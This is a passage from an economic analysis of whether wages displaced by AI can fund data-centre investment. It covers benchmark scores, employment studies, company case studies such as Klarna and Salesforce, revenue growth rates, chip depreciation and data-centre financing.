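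Even forecasters who expect heavy job losses don't expect enough to satisfy the formula. Goldman Sachs' Joseph Briggs estimates that the transition to AI could displace up to 9% of American workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In June, he put the number at 15 million people over ten years. If they all earned $100,000, well above the average wage, their pay would total $1.5 trillion a year. Providers would receive $450 billion of that at a 30% share and $150 billion at 10%.

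Amodei's forecast covers fewer people but a shorter period. If a quarter of the 48 million American office jobs are entry-level and pay $60,000, losing half of them would free $360 billion a year in wages. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman has counted only 208,000 layoffs that employers blame on AI. At $100,000 each, that is about $21 billion of pay.

Briggs also found that employers tend to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during periods of growth but fell sharply in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. If AI follows this pattern, payroll savings will come in bursts during recessions. That would be awkward for AI companies, because their customers would then have less to spend on anything else.

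The main objection to this part of the argument is that employers already pay for AI that helps staff who keep their jobs. If American employers spent $10,000 a year on such AI for each of the country's 48 million office workers, the total would be $480 billion, about 30% of the $1.6 trillion that end customers might have to pay. The United States accounts for roughly a quarter of the world economy, so the rest of the world could plausibly pay the remainder.

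But $10,000 a year is a lot for an assistant. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, half the freed time goes into useful work, and integration costs $1,000 a year, AI would have to save 22% of working hours to break even, after subtracting the time spent checking its output. Users in the United States now report saving about 5%. Even at 22%, $10,000 of the $11,000 benefit would go to the provider, leaving the employer little reason to buy. Better agents could save much more time, and selling assistants is the easiest way for revenue to grow without layoffs, but those sales aren't yet close to filling the gap.

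Assistance and replacement are also harder to separate than the argument implies. A firm with 100 employees that gains 11% in useful time could leave 11 posts empty as people resign, cutting its total pay by $1.1 million a year without laying anyone off. The AI provider would benefit as much as it would from layoffs, and the people who would otherwise have been hired would be in much the same position as people who had been laid off.

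### How much of the wage providers can keep

Sequoia's essay begins with a company that spends $10,000 a year on accounting software and $120,000 on an accountant to close its books. A seller of better software competes for the $10,000, while a seller who closes the books, a service the essay calls an "autopilot", competes for the $120,000. Companies spend about six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, so the essay treats all spending on labour as the eventual market.

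Bek recommends starting with work that companies already outsource. Companies have a budget for this work and are used to buying a result, so they can switch to an AI service by changing supplier, without the reorganisation that replacing their own staff would require. The ten markets on Bek's list, from insurance brokerage to management consulting, total $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year. If AI services took over all ten and charged 30% of the current price, they would earn $340 billion to $420 billion. Bek doubts that AI can take over most of consulting, the largest of the ten, and some of the estimates cover only the United States.

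The argument is weakest on price. An AI service that charged 30% of the accountant's pay would earn $36,000, more than three times the software budget. At 3% it would earn $3,600, less than the company already pays for software.

The best evidence on this share comes from *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026). Stevens works for Ramp, a business payments company, and tracked what thousands of its customers spent from 2021 to 2025 on OpenAI, Anthropic and freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Firms that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT appeared had more to gain from AI, so Stevens compared how their spending changed with that of firms that used freelancers little. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the firms that relied on freelancers most spent 3 cents more on AI. The next group spent 30 cents more, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

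The 3-cent figure is uncertain. The paper also puts the saving at 20 to 25 times the cost, which would mean 4 or 5 cents. The heaviest users of freelancers were already spending unusually large amounts in late 2021, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with AI. Stevens couldn't identify spending on Google's or Microsoft's AI, or the cost of staff who run the new systems, so the true bill is higher. Freelance tasks are also small and easy to specify, which may make them cheaper to automate than a permanent job.

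Linas, who writes a newsletter on financial technology, contrasts the 3 cents with Sequoia's essay and notes that other large venture capital firms, including Y Combinator and a16z, share Sequoia's view. The 3-cent figure is a serious problem for estimates that base the size of the AI market on total wages. At 3 cents on the dollar, Mechanize's $18 trillion of American pay would bring in $540 billion, and only if AI replaced every worker in the country.

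Yet the same firms' total spending on AI suggests a better outlook for providers. *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026) reports that by the first quarter of 2026, freelance marketplaces had fallen from 0.66% of the firms' spending to 0.10%, while OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from nothing to almost 6%. For every dollar the marketplaces lost, the two AI companies gained more than ten, so most of that money must have come from somewhere other than freelancers' pay. It could have come from other software, profits or the wages of people the firms chose not to hire, since the figures don't fully cover payroll. Ramp's customers may also be keener on technology than the average company.

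Competition between providers pushes prices towards the cost of computing. That cost can still be a large part of a wage if the work uses enough tokens. Suppose an agent does five coding jobs every working day, each using 4 million tokens. Over 240 working days it uses 4.8 billion tokens. At the illustrative price of $10 per million, these cost $48,000 a year, about half of a $100,000 wage. At Kingsley's production cost of $1.56 per million, they cost about $7,500.

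Charging only full cost would still repay the owners of the machines, because the $1.56 already includes a return on their investment. But to bring in $2.5 trillion a year at $7,500 per agent, they would have to sell the work of 333 million agents, seven times the number of American office workers. Cheap AI could therefore still produce large revenue, but only if the world wants far more office work than people now perform, or if each piece of work uses far more computing.

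Workers can also compete on price. If displaced office staff offer to do a $100,000 job for $80,000, no employer will pay an AI provider $90,000 to do it. This objection is strongest when providers hope to collect nearly the whole wage. If competition has already driven the price of AI down to $10,000, wages would have to fall by 90% before they limited what the provider could charge. Lower wages also raise the number of jobs the formula requires when the provider's share is a fixed percentage. At 30% of an $80,000 wage, Ivezic's $2.5 trillion would require 104 million jobs instead of 83 million.

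Wages can also fall without AI doing any work. Capex Watch points out that an employer who could replace staff with AI has a stronger position in pay negotiations. *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* (Hale, 2026) describes research suggesting that AI may be restraining pay even where it isn't taking jobs. An employer who uses the threat of AI to avoid a pay rise keeps the money, and the AI provider gets nothing. The labour share in American business outside farming recently fell to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but the official statistics don't attribute the fall to AI. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence that the data centres are paying off.

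### Who would buy the output

The last objection is that mass replacement of workers would reduce the revenue it is meant to produce, because workers are also customers. People without salaries cancel subscriptions and buy less from the companies that pay for AI.

Suppose a company replaces 100 workers who earn $100,000 a year each and pays an AI provider $3 million a year instead. The workers lose $10 million a year in wages. The company saves $7 million, which it can pay to shareholders, spend on other things or pass on through lower prices. The provider pays for chips, staff and electricity out of its $3 million and keeps any profit. The $10 million is still somebody's income, but it goes to different people.

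Total spending can still fall, because richer people save a larger share of their income. If the workers spent 95 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 60, spending drops from $9.5 million to $6 million. The drop matters less if the recipients invest their savings, for example in new factories or data centres, because investment is also spending. Central banks can encourage this by cutting interest rates, and governments can tax the owners and pay the unemployed. None of these responses is automatic, and they may come too slowly.

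The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows how far the income could move. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Multiplying those shares by Brown's GDP figures gives the division of income:

| January 2030 | No AI | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
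| US GDP | $33.6 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Workers' share | 60% | 45% |
| Workers' income | $20.1 trillion | $20.0 trillion |
| Everyone else's income | $13.4 trillion | $24.4 trillion |

Total pay is almost the same in both columns, and nearly all of the extra $11 trillion goes to the owners of capital. Workers as a group could buy about as much as before, although those who had lost their jobs could buy less. So the objection is wrong in this scenario, as long as the owners spend or invest their gains.

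The concern that lost wages will reduce spending has more force if AI replaces workers without adding much to output. Pay would then fall in absolute terms, as in PIMCO's calculation, and subscriptions and advertising would suffer first because both depend on ordinary households. Individual employers have little reason to hold back, because a firm that cuts its payroll by $10 million keeps the whole saving, while the lost spending falls almost entirely on other companies. Briggs expects AI layoffs to deepen a recession that has already begun, which is when the lost spending would hurt AI companies most.

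## Evidence on whether AI is replacing white-collar workers

If the money employers now spend on wages is going to fund the data centres, payrolls should already be shrinking in the work AI does best, and AI companies should be receiving part of the savings as sales. Researchers know much more about payrolls than about where the savings went.

### Tests built from paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, built it with the data company Scale AI. The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the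 AI's result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's result is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in late 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best score is probably higher now. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the AI, and its success depended more on the kind of work.

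The Remote Labor Index score is far below the 83% that GPT-5.4 reached on GDPval. GDPval tasks come with the brief and the files, and the output is something like a report or a spreadsheet, while many Remote Labor Index projects require specialised software and a finished product. Office work is more like the GDPval tasks, so the Remote Labor Index score probably understates what AI could do in an accounts department.

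But AI scores poorly on difficult office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gave agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files of client records. SemiAnalysis's *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers the fields where the firm expects AI to earn its first trillion dollars, and software developers, lawyers and financiers supplied some of its problems. The best score on *GDPx* was 12%.

| Test | Work | Best result |
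|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals on 83% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Claude Fable 5 matched or beat professionals on 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 high-value fields | 12% (early November 2026) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 tax assignments | Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts (autumn 2026) |

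Different pass marks account for part of the spread. An attempt at a tax assignment passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. That rule is sensible for tax returns, but many human drafts would also fail it.

EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra. The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which compares models with each other, not with people. Under its Elo ratings, a lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1,856, so Opus should win only about 51% of direct comparisons. An employer who could replace someone with Opus could do about as well with an open-weight model, which makes it hard for Anthropic to charge much of that person's wage.

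The Remote Labor Index also gives a rough idea of what replacement costs. According to Scale AI, the median project was worth $200 and took a person about 11.5 hours, and the average project was worth about $580. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every project reached that limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in tokens, because only 15.8% of projects succeeded. A client who tried AI first on every project would save money only if the tokens cost less than about $92 per project on average. A client who knew in advance which projects would succeed would pay at most $150 for work worth $580 on average, so the AI provider would collect up to about a quarter of the freelancer's fee. The real share would be lower, because the testers set the limit so that most projects wouldn't reach it.

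Clients also have to find the failures. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client needed was crude. An AI agent that the testers used as a judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. For now, checking this kind of work takes a skilled person, and employers have to subtract the cost of that person's time from what they save by using AI.

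Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that higher scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Somebody has already decided what to make and gathered the materials. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If that continues, many workers will hand over part of their jobs to AI before many jobs disappear completely.

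### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's own researchers are unusually heavy users of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working unaided completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement may come from choosing better.

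The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 240 working days that comes to $576,000 a year, nearly six times the cost of a $100,000 office worker. That would cover much or all of a leading AI researcher's salary and stock.

Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the median daily cost of $2,400 per researcher by 5.7 gives about $420 per agent workday, close to the $417 per working day for an employee who costs $100,000 a year. The match is partly luck, because the calculation mixes a median with an average. But it suggests that an agent working continuously at list prices isn't much cheaper per hour than an ordinary office worker, and saves money only if it gets more done in that time.

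When OpenAI uses its own models, it pays only what they cost to run. If that is 15% of the list price, as Anthropic's 85% margin would imply, the median researcher's agents cost about $86,000 a year in computing. This use brings in no revenue, so OpenAI has to pay for it with customers' or investors' money.

These researchers have also kept their jobs. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The researchers' use of agents has added a large AI bill on top of their salaries.

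If other employers followed, the data centres could pay for themselves without mass layoffs. One million people each using $576,000 of AI a year would bring in $576 billion, above the $390 billion to $560 billion a year that AI equipment bought through 2026 has to earn. But few workers do work valuable enough to justify that expense. Uber's cap of $1,500 per seat, if it is monthly, allows $18,000 a year, 1/32 of that amount.

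OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team of ten lost four people, the pay of those four would cover agents worth two-thirds of a salary for each of the six who remained. If those agents cost $576,000 a year per person, the exchange would break even for researchers who cost about $860,000 each. The answers are hypothetical and come from people who work for a company that sells agents, but they suggest that some teams would choose fewer people and more AI if they had to pay for both from one budget.

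Use also grew quickly outside research at OpenAI. Median use rose 32-fold in its customer support department and 13-fold in its legal department between November 2025 and June 2026, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*.

### What the employment studies found

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI can do and compares workers of the same age in the most and least exposed ones. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed.

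A relative decline can include jobs that were never created as well as jobs that disappeared. If a firm had 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in the least exposed jobs, and the second group grew to 110, a 13% relative decline would leave the first group at about 96, 14 fewer than if it had kept pace. Four of the 14 are existing jobs that the firm cut or left unfilled, and the other ten are jobs that it might have created without AI.

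The gap has since widened. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. The study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level.

In Denmark, chatbots had an average effect close to zero on workers' earnings and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces to official data on pay and hours. It compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Workers received only 3% to 7% of the value of the time they saved as higher pay. The data end in 2024, before employers used agents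 widely, so the finding is stronger evidence about chatbots than about the AI now on sale.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, uses the government's monthly household survey to track how much the mix of occupations across the American labour market has changed since a starting date. It measures the change as the smallest share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. In October 2025, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues reported that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. Some of the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

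These findings are compatible. If the exposed occupations would otherwise employ three million workers aged 22 to 25, which is a guess, a 19% shortfall is 570,000 jobs. That is about 0.35% of American employment, too little to stand out in data on the whole labour market, and many of the people affected will have found other work.

Goldman Sachs also finds that the effect is concentrated in a few occupations. It counted 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers never refill. Goldman's model, which is meant to include them, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, mostly in occupations such as marketing, graphic design and customer service.

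In August, Goldman described AI's effects on jobs as confined to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, a Goldman memo described them as visible in finance, telecoms and administrative services too (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Goldman found that entry-level workers are more vulnerable to displacement (PYMNTS, 2026, *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*). But it says workers aged 35 and over suffer most after losing a job, and finding another takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

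Clients can replace freelancers without laying anyone off, by not offering them new contracts. Siddiq and Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026. Demand in the job categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' records and qualifications became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

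Raw counts of job postings fell much further. Writing projects fell 32% in 2025 and translation projects fell 20%, according to Huxiu's *Freelance Platform Data Show Side Income Getting Harder to Earn* (2026, in Chinese). Entry-level projects fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but all projects fell 19.1%, so at least some of the decline reflects a general slump on the platform.

### Other causes of the same cuts

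ChatGPT's effects on employment are hard to isolate because it was released in November 2022, while the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Its rate rose from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the summer of 2023. Higher rates hurt technology companies most, because investors had been paying for growth expected years ahead. Those companies employ many programmers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI.

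Many of the same companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. When Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, its workforce had almost doubled since 2019. Advertisements for software jobs on the recruitment site Indeed had been falling since the spring of 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues anticipated this objection by comparing workers more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, and the gap remained when they left out technology companies. But a rate rise can affect some workers more than others. A company that postpones new projects may stop hiring junior programmers while keeping its maintenance staff, and the difference would look like an effect of AI. Interest rates explain less of the gap's widening since 2025, because the central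 bank began cutting them in September 2024.

Companies' own explanations for job cuts are unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts for which employers cited AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265, a drop too large to be explained by a change in AI's ability to do office work. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and firms choose the reason they give. Blaming AI lets a company present cuts as modernisation, and more than half of the IT companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, mentioned AI and labour together on their latest earnings calls. Economic conditions have since overtaken AI as the reason employers give most often in 2026.

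Some employers cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI does the work. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April that, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". If a hyperscaler dismisses 10,000 people who cost $250,000 each, it saves $2.5 billion a year, about 0.3% of what the five largest spenders will invest in 2026. Moving that money from wages to data centres increases investment without adding customer revenue, so the industry has to earn more later.

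Jobs from the construction boom partly offset the losses in national employment figures. Goldman estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the trend in construction generally. Most of that work ends when the buildings are finished.

### Where the saved wages went

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, provides the most detailed case. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. It didn't publish what it paid OpenAI. If each conversation used 10,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, Klarna would have paid about 10 cents a conversation, or $2.8 million a year. OpenAI would then have received about 6% of the total saving.

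An outside supplier could have charged Klarna far more. The software company Intercom has charged 99 cents for each customer query its AI agent resolves. At that price, Klarna's 27.6 million conversations a year would cost up to $27 million, almost two-thirds of the saving. The difference between the two bills gives large companies a strong reason to build such tools themselves.

Smaller companies may have to buy from a supplier, but little of the money reaches data centres. Gartner estimated in 2019 that a call, chat or email handled by a person cost a company about $8. A supplier charging 99 cents collects 12% of that. If the money divides as in Exponential View's example, about 7% reaches the model developer and 4% the cloud company.

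Klarna's other savings went largely to its remaining staff. The company said in late 2025 that its workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 to 2,900 since 2022, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, while average pay per employee rose from $126,000 to $203,000. On those figures, its total pay bill fell by only about 15%, though its workforce nearly halved. Part of the rise in average pay may have come from lower-paid employees leaving.

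In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered the quality of its customer service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept using its AI assistant, which it said was doing the work of about 850 human agents by late 2025.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were answering phones. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 they could keep their jobs. Gartner had forecast in March 2025 that half of the organisations planning to cut their customer service staff heavily because of AI would abandon the plan by 2027.

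Salesforce, which sells customer-service AI, went further than either. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and the company later estimated that this saved $100 million a year. That is only about $25,000 for each post. Salesforce moved some of those people into other jobs and probably employed others in countries with lower wages. Klarna was preparing to go public and Salesforce was advertising its own product, so both had reasons to make the effect of AI sound large.

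IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had replaced a couple of hundred people in human resources, but that total employment had risen because the company spent the savings on hiring more programmers and salespeople.

On the freelance marketplace Upwork, there were 90% more generative AI contracts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The average payment was 13% lower, so clients spent about 65% more on these contracts in total. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with Upwork, also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Some of the money clients save by using AI for small jobs therefore goes to people who do larger ones.

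### Do AI sales rise where payrolls fall?

Evidence confirming the wage-replacement argument would have to show the same firms cutting payroll while maintaining output, increasing their AI spending by a large part of the saving, and not rehiring. AI companies' sales would then grow fastest in the periods and industries with the deepest cuts.

In 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion in October, while the layoffs that employers blamed on AI fell from their record to their lowest monthly figure of the year. Layoffs are a poor measure of replacement because they leave out unfilled posts, but a firm paying for AI with the wages of dismissed workers would have had to dismiss them first.

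The estimated loss of pay is also too small to explain most of the leading AI developers' sales. Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month would amount to 132,000 jobs over a year, or about $13 billion of pay at $100,000 each. The guess of 570,000 missing jobs for young workers implies about $34 billion a year at $60,000 each. If AI providers had collected between 3% and 30% of that larger sum, as Stevens's estimates for freelance work suggest, they would have received $1 billion to $10 billion. Customers pay the two leading developers about $150 billion. Even if the true loss of pay were three times as large, it would account for at most about a fifth of those sales.

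So far, customers have therefore paid for AI mostly with money that didn't come from replacing workers, which counts against the claim that only replacing workers can bring in revenue on a large scale. This is weaker evidence about the next few hundred billion dollars of revenue, because agents that finish a few hours' work unaided are only months old, and an employer who has just bought them may take years to reorganise.

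*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the layoffs to come later, with the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market lasting another year. It also reports that sceptics doubt that employers keep people mainly for what they produce. If Goldman is right, layoff counts in 2027 will stay low whether or not the argument is correct. Pay records and AI bills from the same firms would be better evidence. Stevens's data from Ramp come closest, although they don't fully cover payroll.

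## Whether revenue can grow before the equipment and the financing run out

If employers take years to reorganise their work around agents, the revenue may come too late for the people who paid for the first data centres. In the meantime, the chips lose value and lenders charge interest.

### The growth rate needed

The yearly growth that takes sales from their current level to the required level is:

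growth needed = (required / current)^(1/years) − 1

Customers pay about $150 billion a year through OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting from that figure in late 2026, sales would have to grow at these rates every year:

| Yearly revenue required | Reached in 3 years | In 4 years | In 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $390 billion (owners of equipment bought through 2026, low estimate) | 38% | 27% | 17% |
| $1.6 trillion (customers' payments, if 30% reaches the owners) | 120% | 81% | 48% |
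| $3.55 trillion (Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for American capacity) | 187% | 121% | 69% |

The first row understates the growth needed, because it assumes that owners collect every dollar customers pay. The starting point is too low, because it covers only two developers. If customers already pay $250 billion in total, revenue would have to grow 59% a year, instead of 81%, to reach $1.6 trillion in four years.

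The two developers' revenue has recently grown much faster than any rate in the table. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run-rate was a little over $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. By late 2026, less than a year later, their combined run-rate had risen about 4.5-fold to about $131 billion. That figure excludes the OpenAI partner sales that the $150 billion includes.

AI revenue would have to grow 81% a year for four years from about $150 billion. Earlier products grew at similar rates only while they were much smaller. Amazon's cloud business grew 70% in 2015, when its sales reached $7.9 billion, but only 13% in 2023, when they reached $91 billion. iPhone sales rose from about $25 billion in Apple's 2010 financial year to about $80 billion in 2012, or 79% a year, and then their growth slowed sharply.

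Nvidia has come closer. Its data-centre sales grew from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to an annual rate of $356 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than doubling each year on average. But its main buyers were a few rich companies, and their spending on chips is part of the investment that AI customers now have to repay.

Growth rates usually fall as a business gets bigger. If AI sales grew 100% in the first year and the growth rate then halved every year, they would rise from $150 billion to about $630 billion by late 2030. That would meet the figure in the first row of the table but well under half of the figure in the second.

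### What an idle machine costs

A $1,000 machine that lasts six years must generate $230 a year to earn investors 10% a year. If it stands idle for the first two years, it must generate $382 in each of the other four. After three idle years, it must generate $535 a year, and by then newer chips will probably have lowered the price customers will pay. For a building that lasts 20 years, two idle years raise the yearly amount by only 26%, so a careful owner finishes the building and connects the power before taking delivery of the chips.

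Many owners can't time it that well. Reuters' *How Big Tech's $630b AI splurge will fall short* reports that nearly 60% of data-centre projects ran more than three months late in 2025. Makers of suitable gas turbines have effectively sold out until 2029, and transformers take up to 100 weeks to arrive in Europe. A company that holds $10 billion of chips for a year while it waits for a transformer loses one of their six years of useful life, worth about $1.7 billion, and forgoes $1 billion of return. Overruns can also raise the cost of a $1 billion project to $1.3 billion or more.

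Local opposition adds to the delays. New York paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centres for up to a year from 14 July 2026, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

McKinsey's *Powering AI* concludes that the United States is unlikely to build too many data centres and will probably be short of 30 to 55 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. The evidence for the power shortage is strong, but the argument about data centres is weaker. It relies partly on hyperscalers' rising spending as evidence of lasting demand, when the dispute is over whether that spending is justified. McKinsey also found that requests to connect large users to the grid total nine times the new demand it expects by 2030, because developers file the same project in several places. When the utility AEP Ohio introduced a special tariff for large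 users, requests there fell from 30 gigawatts to 5.6.

Delays at rivals' sites can help owners whose machines are already running, because the shortage lasts longer and existing capacity keeps its price. Van Nieuwerburgh makes this point and adds that lenders to the unfinished sites could go unpaid.

### Do chips earn for three years or six?

Most of the large cloud companies spread the cost of a server over five or six years. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American housing before the 2008 crash, thinks that is too long. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their expenses by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 as a result. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. If Burry's side is right and chips earn money for only three years, a campus needs about 60% more revenue.

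The chips seem to last physically. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud retired one Nvidia chip nine years after its launch and Microsoft's retired another after eight. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips, in which Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory, but most such errors need only a restart. Operators of a research computer in Illinois replaced six of its 1,056 cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for the older model and 0.82% for the newer one.

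In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Columbia accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes between whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over time correctly and whether the investment earns enough. Rajgopal argues that the continued use of old chips doesn't answer either question. When the cost of computing falls quickly, old capacity loses value even if every machine still works perfectly.

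Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, which no hyperscaler's accounts reflect. Suppose a $40,000 chip brings in $16,000 a year after running costs under a three-year contract, and $5,000 a year for another three years after that. Spreading its cost evenly over six years gives an expense of about $6,700 a year:

| | Years 1–3 | Years 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash earned per year | $16,000 | $5,000 |
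| Expense per year | $6,700 | $6,700 |
| Reported profit per year | $9,300 | –$1,700 |

The six-year life is correct, but the accounts make the purchase look too good for three years and then too bad. The purchase is still sound, because its six years of cash are worth about $49,000 today when discounted at 10%. Without the second contract, the cash is worth just under $39,800, and the owner narrowly misses the target.

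The price of that second contract matters most to neoclouds. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave's lenders assume that its chips last six years and are worth nothing afterwards. Its loan agreements also bar it from selling the servers in the ordinary course of business, so it can recover their cost only by renting them out. Microsoft, which is also a competitor, supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. By the first half of 2026 the largest customer's share had fallen to 40%, which makes CoreWeave less dependent on a single renewal.

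Old chips rent well in late 2026, but current rents can't settle the dispute because almost any working chip rents well during a shortage. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. A good test would come when many contracts are up for renewal after the sites now under construction have opened.

### Moving the losses to lenders and neoclouds

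Hyperscalers once owned most of their data centres, but developers, investment funds and joint ventures now own many of them and borrow heavily to build them. Suppose a $10 billion building loses 40% of its value. If the owners borrowed $2.5 billion, they lose $4 billion and the lenders lose nothing. If they borrowed $8 billion, as is common for such projects, the owners lose their entire $2 billion investment and the lenders lose the other $2 billion.

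Much of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that private credit will supply about $800 billion for hyperscalers' computing between 2025 and 2028, roughly 70% of all the debt.

Meta's Hyperion project shows how the risk can move. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept the rest. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's cost. Meta will be the only tenant of the 2-gigawatt campus. It has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, but it can give up all or part of the site at each renewal. The venture would then try to sell the part Meta gave up, and if the sale price fell below a guaranteed minimum, Meta would have to pay the difference.

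To take an example with invented sums, suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed minimum is $24 billion, and the campus sells for $10 billion. Meta pays the $14 billion difference. The lenders get their money back, while Meta and Blue Owl's investors lose most or all of what they put in. Meta still bears most of the loss. The lenders depend on Meta being able to pay, and Meta is most likely to leave when AI demand has collapsed and its own finances are weaker.

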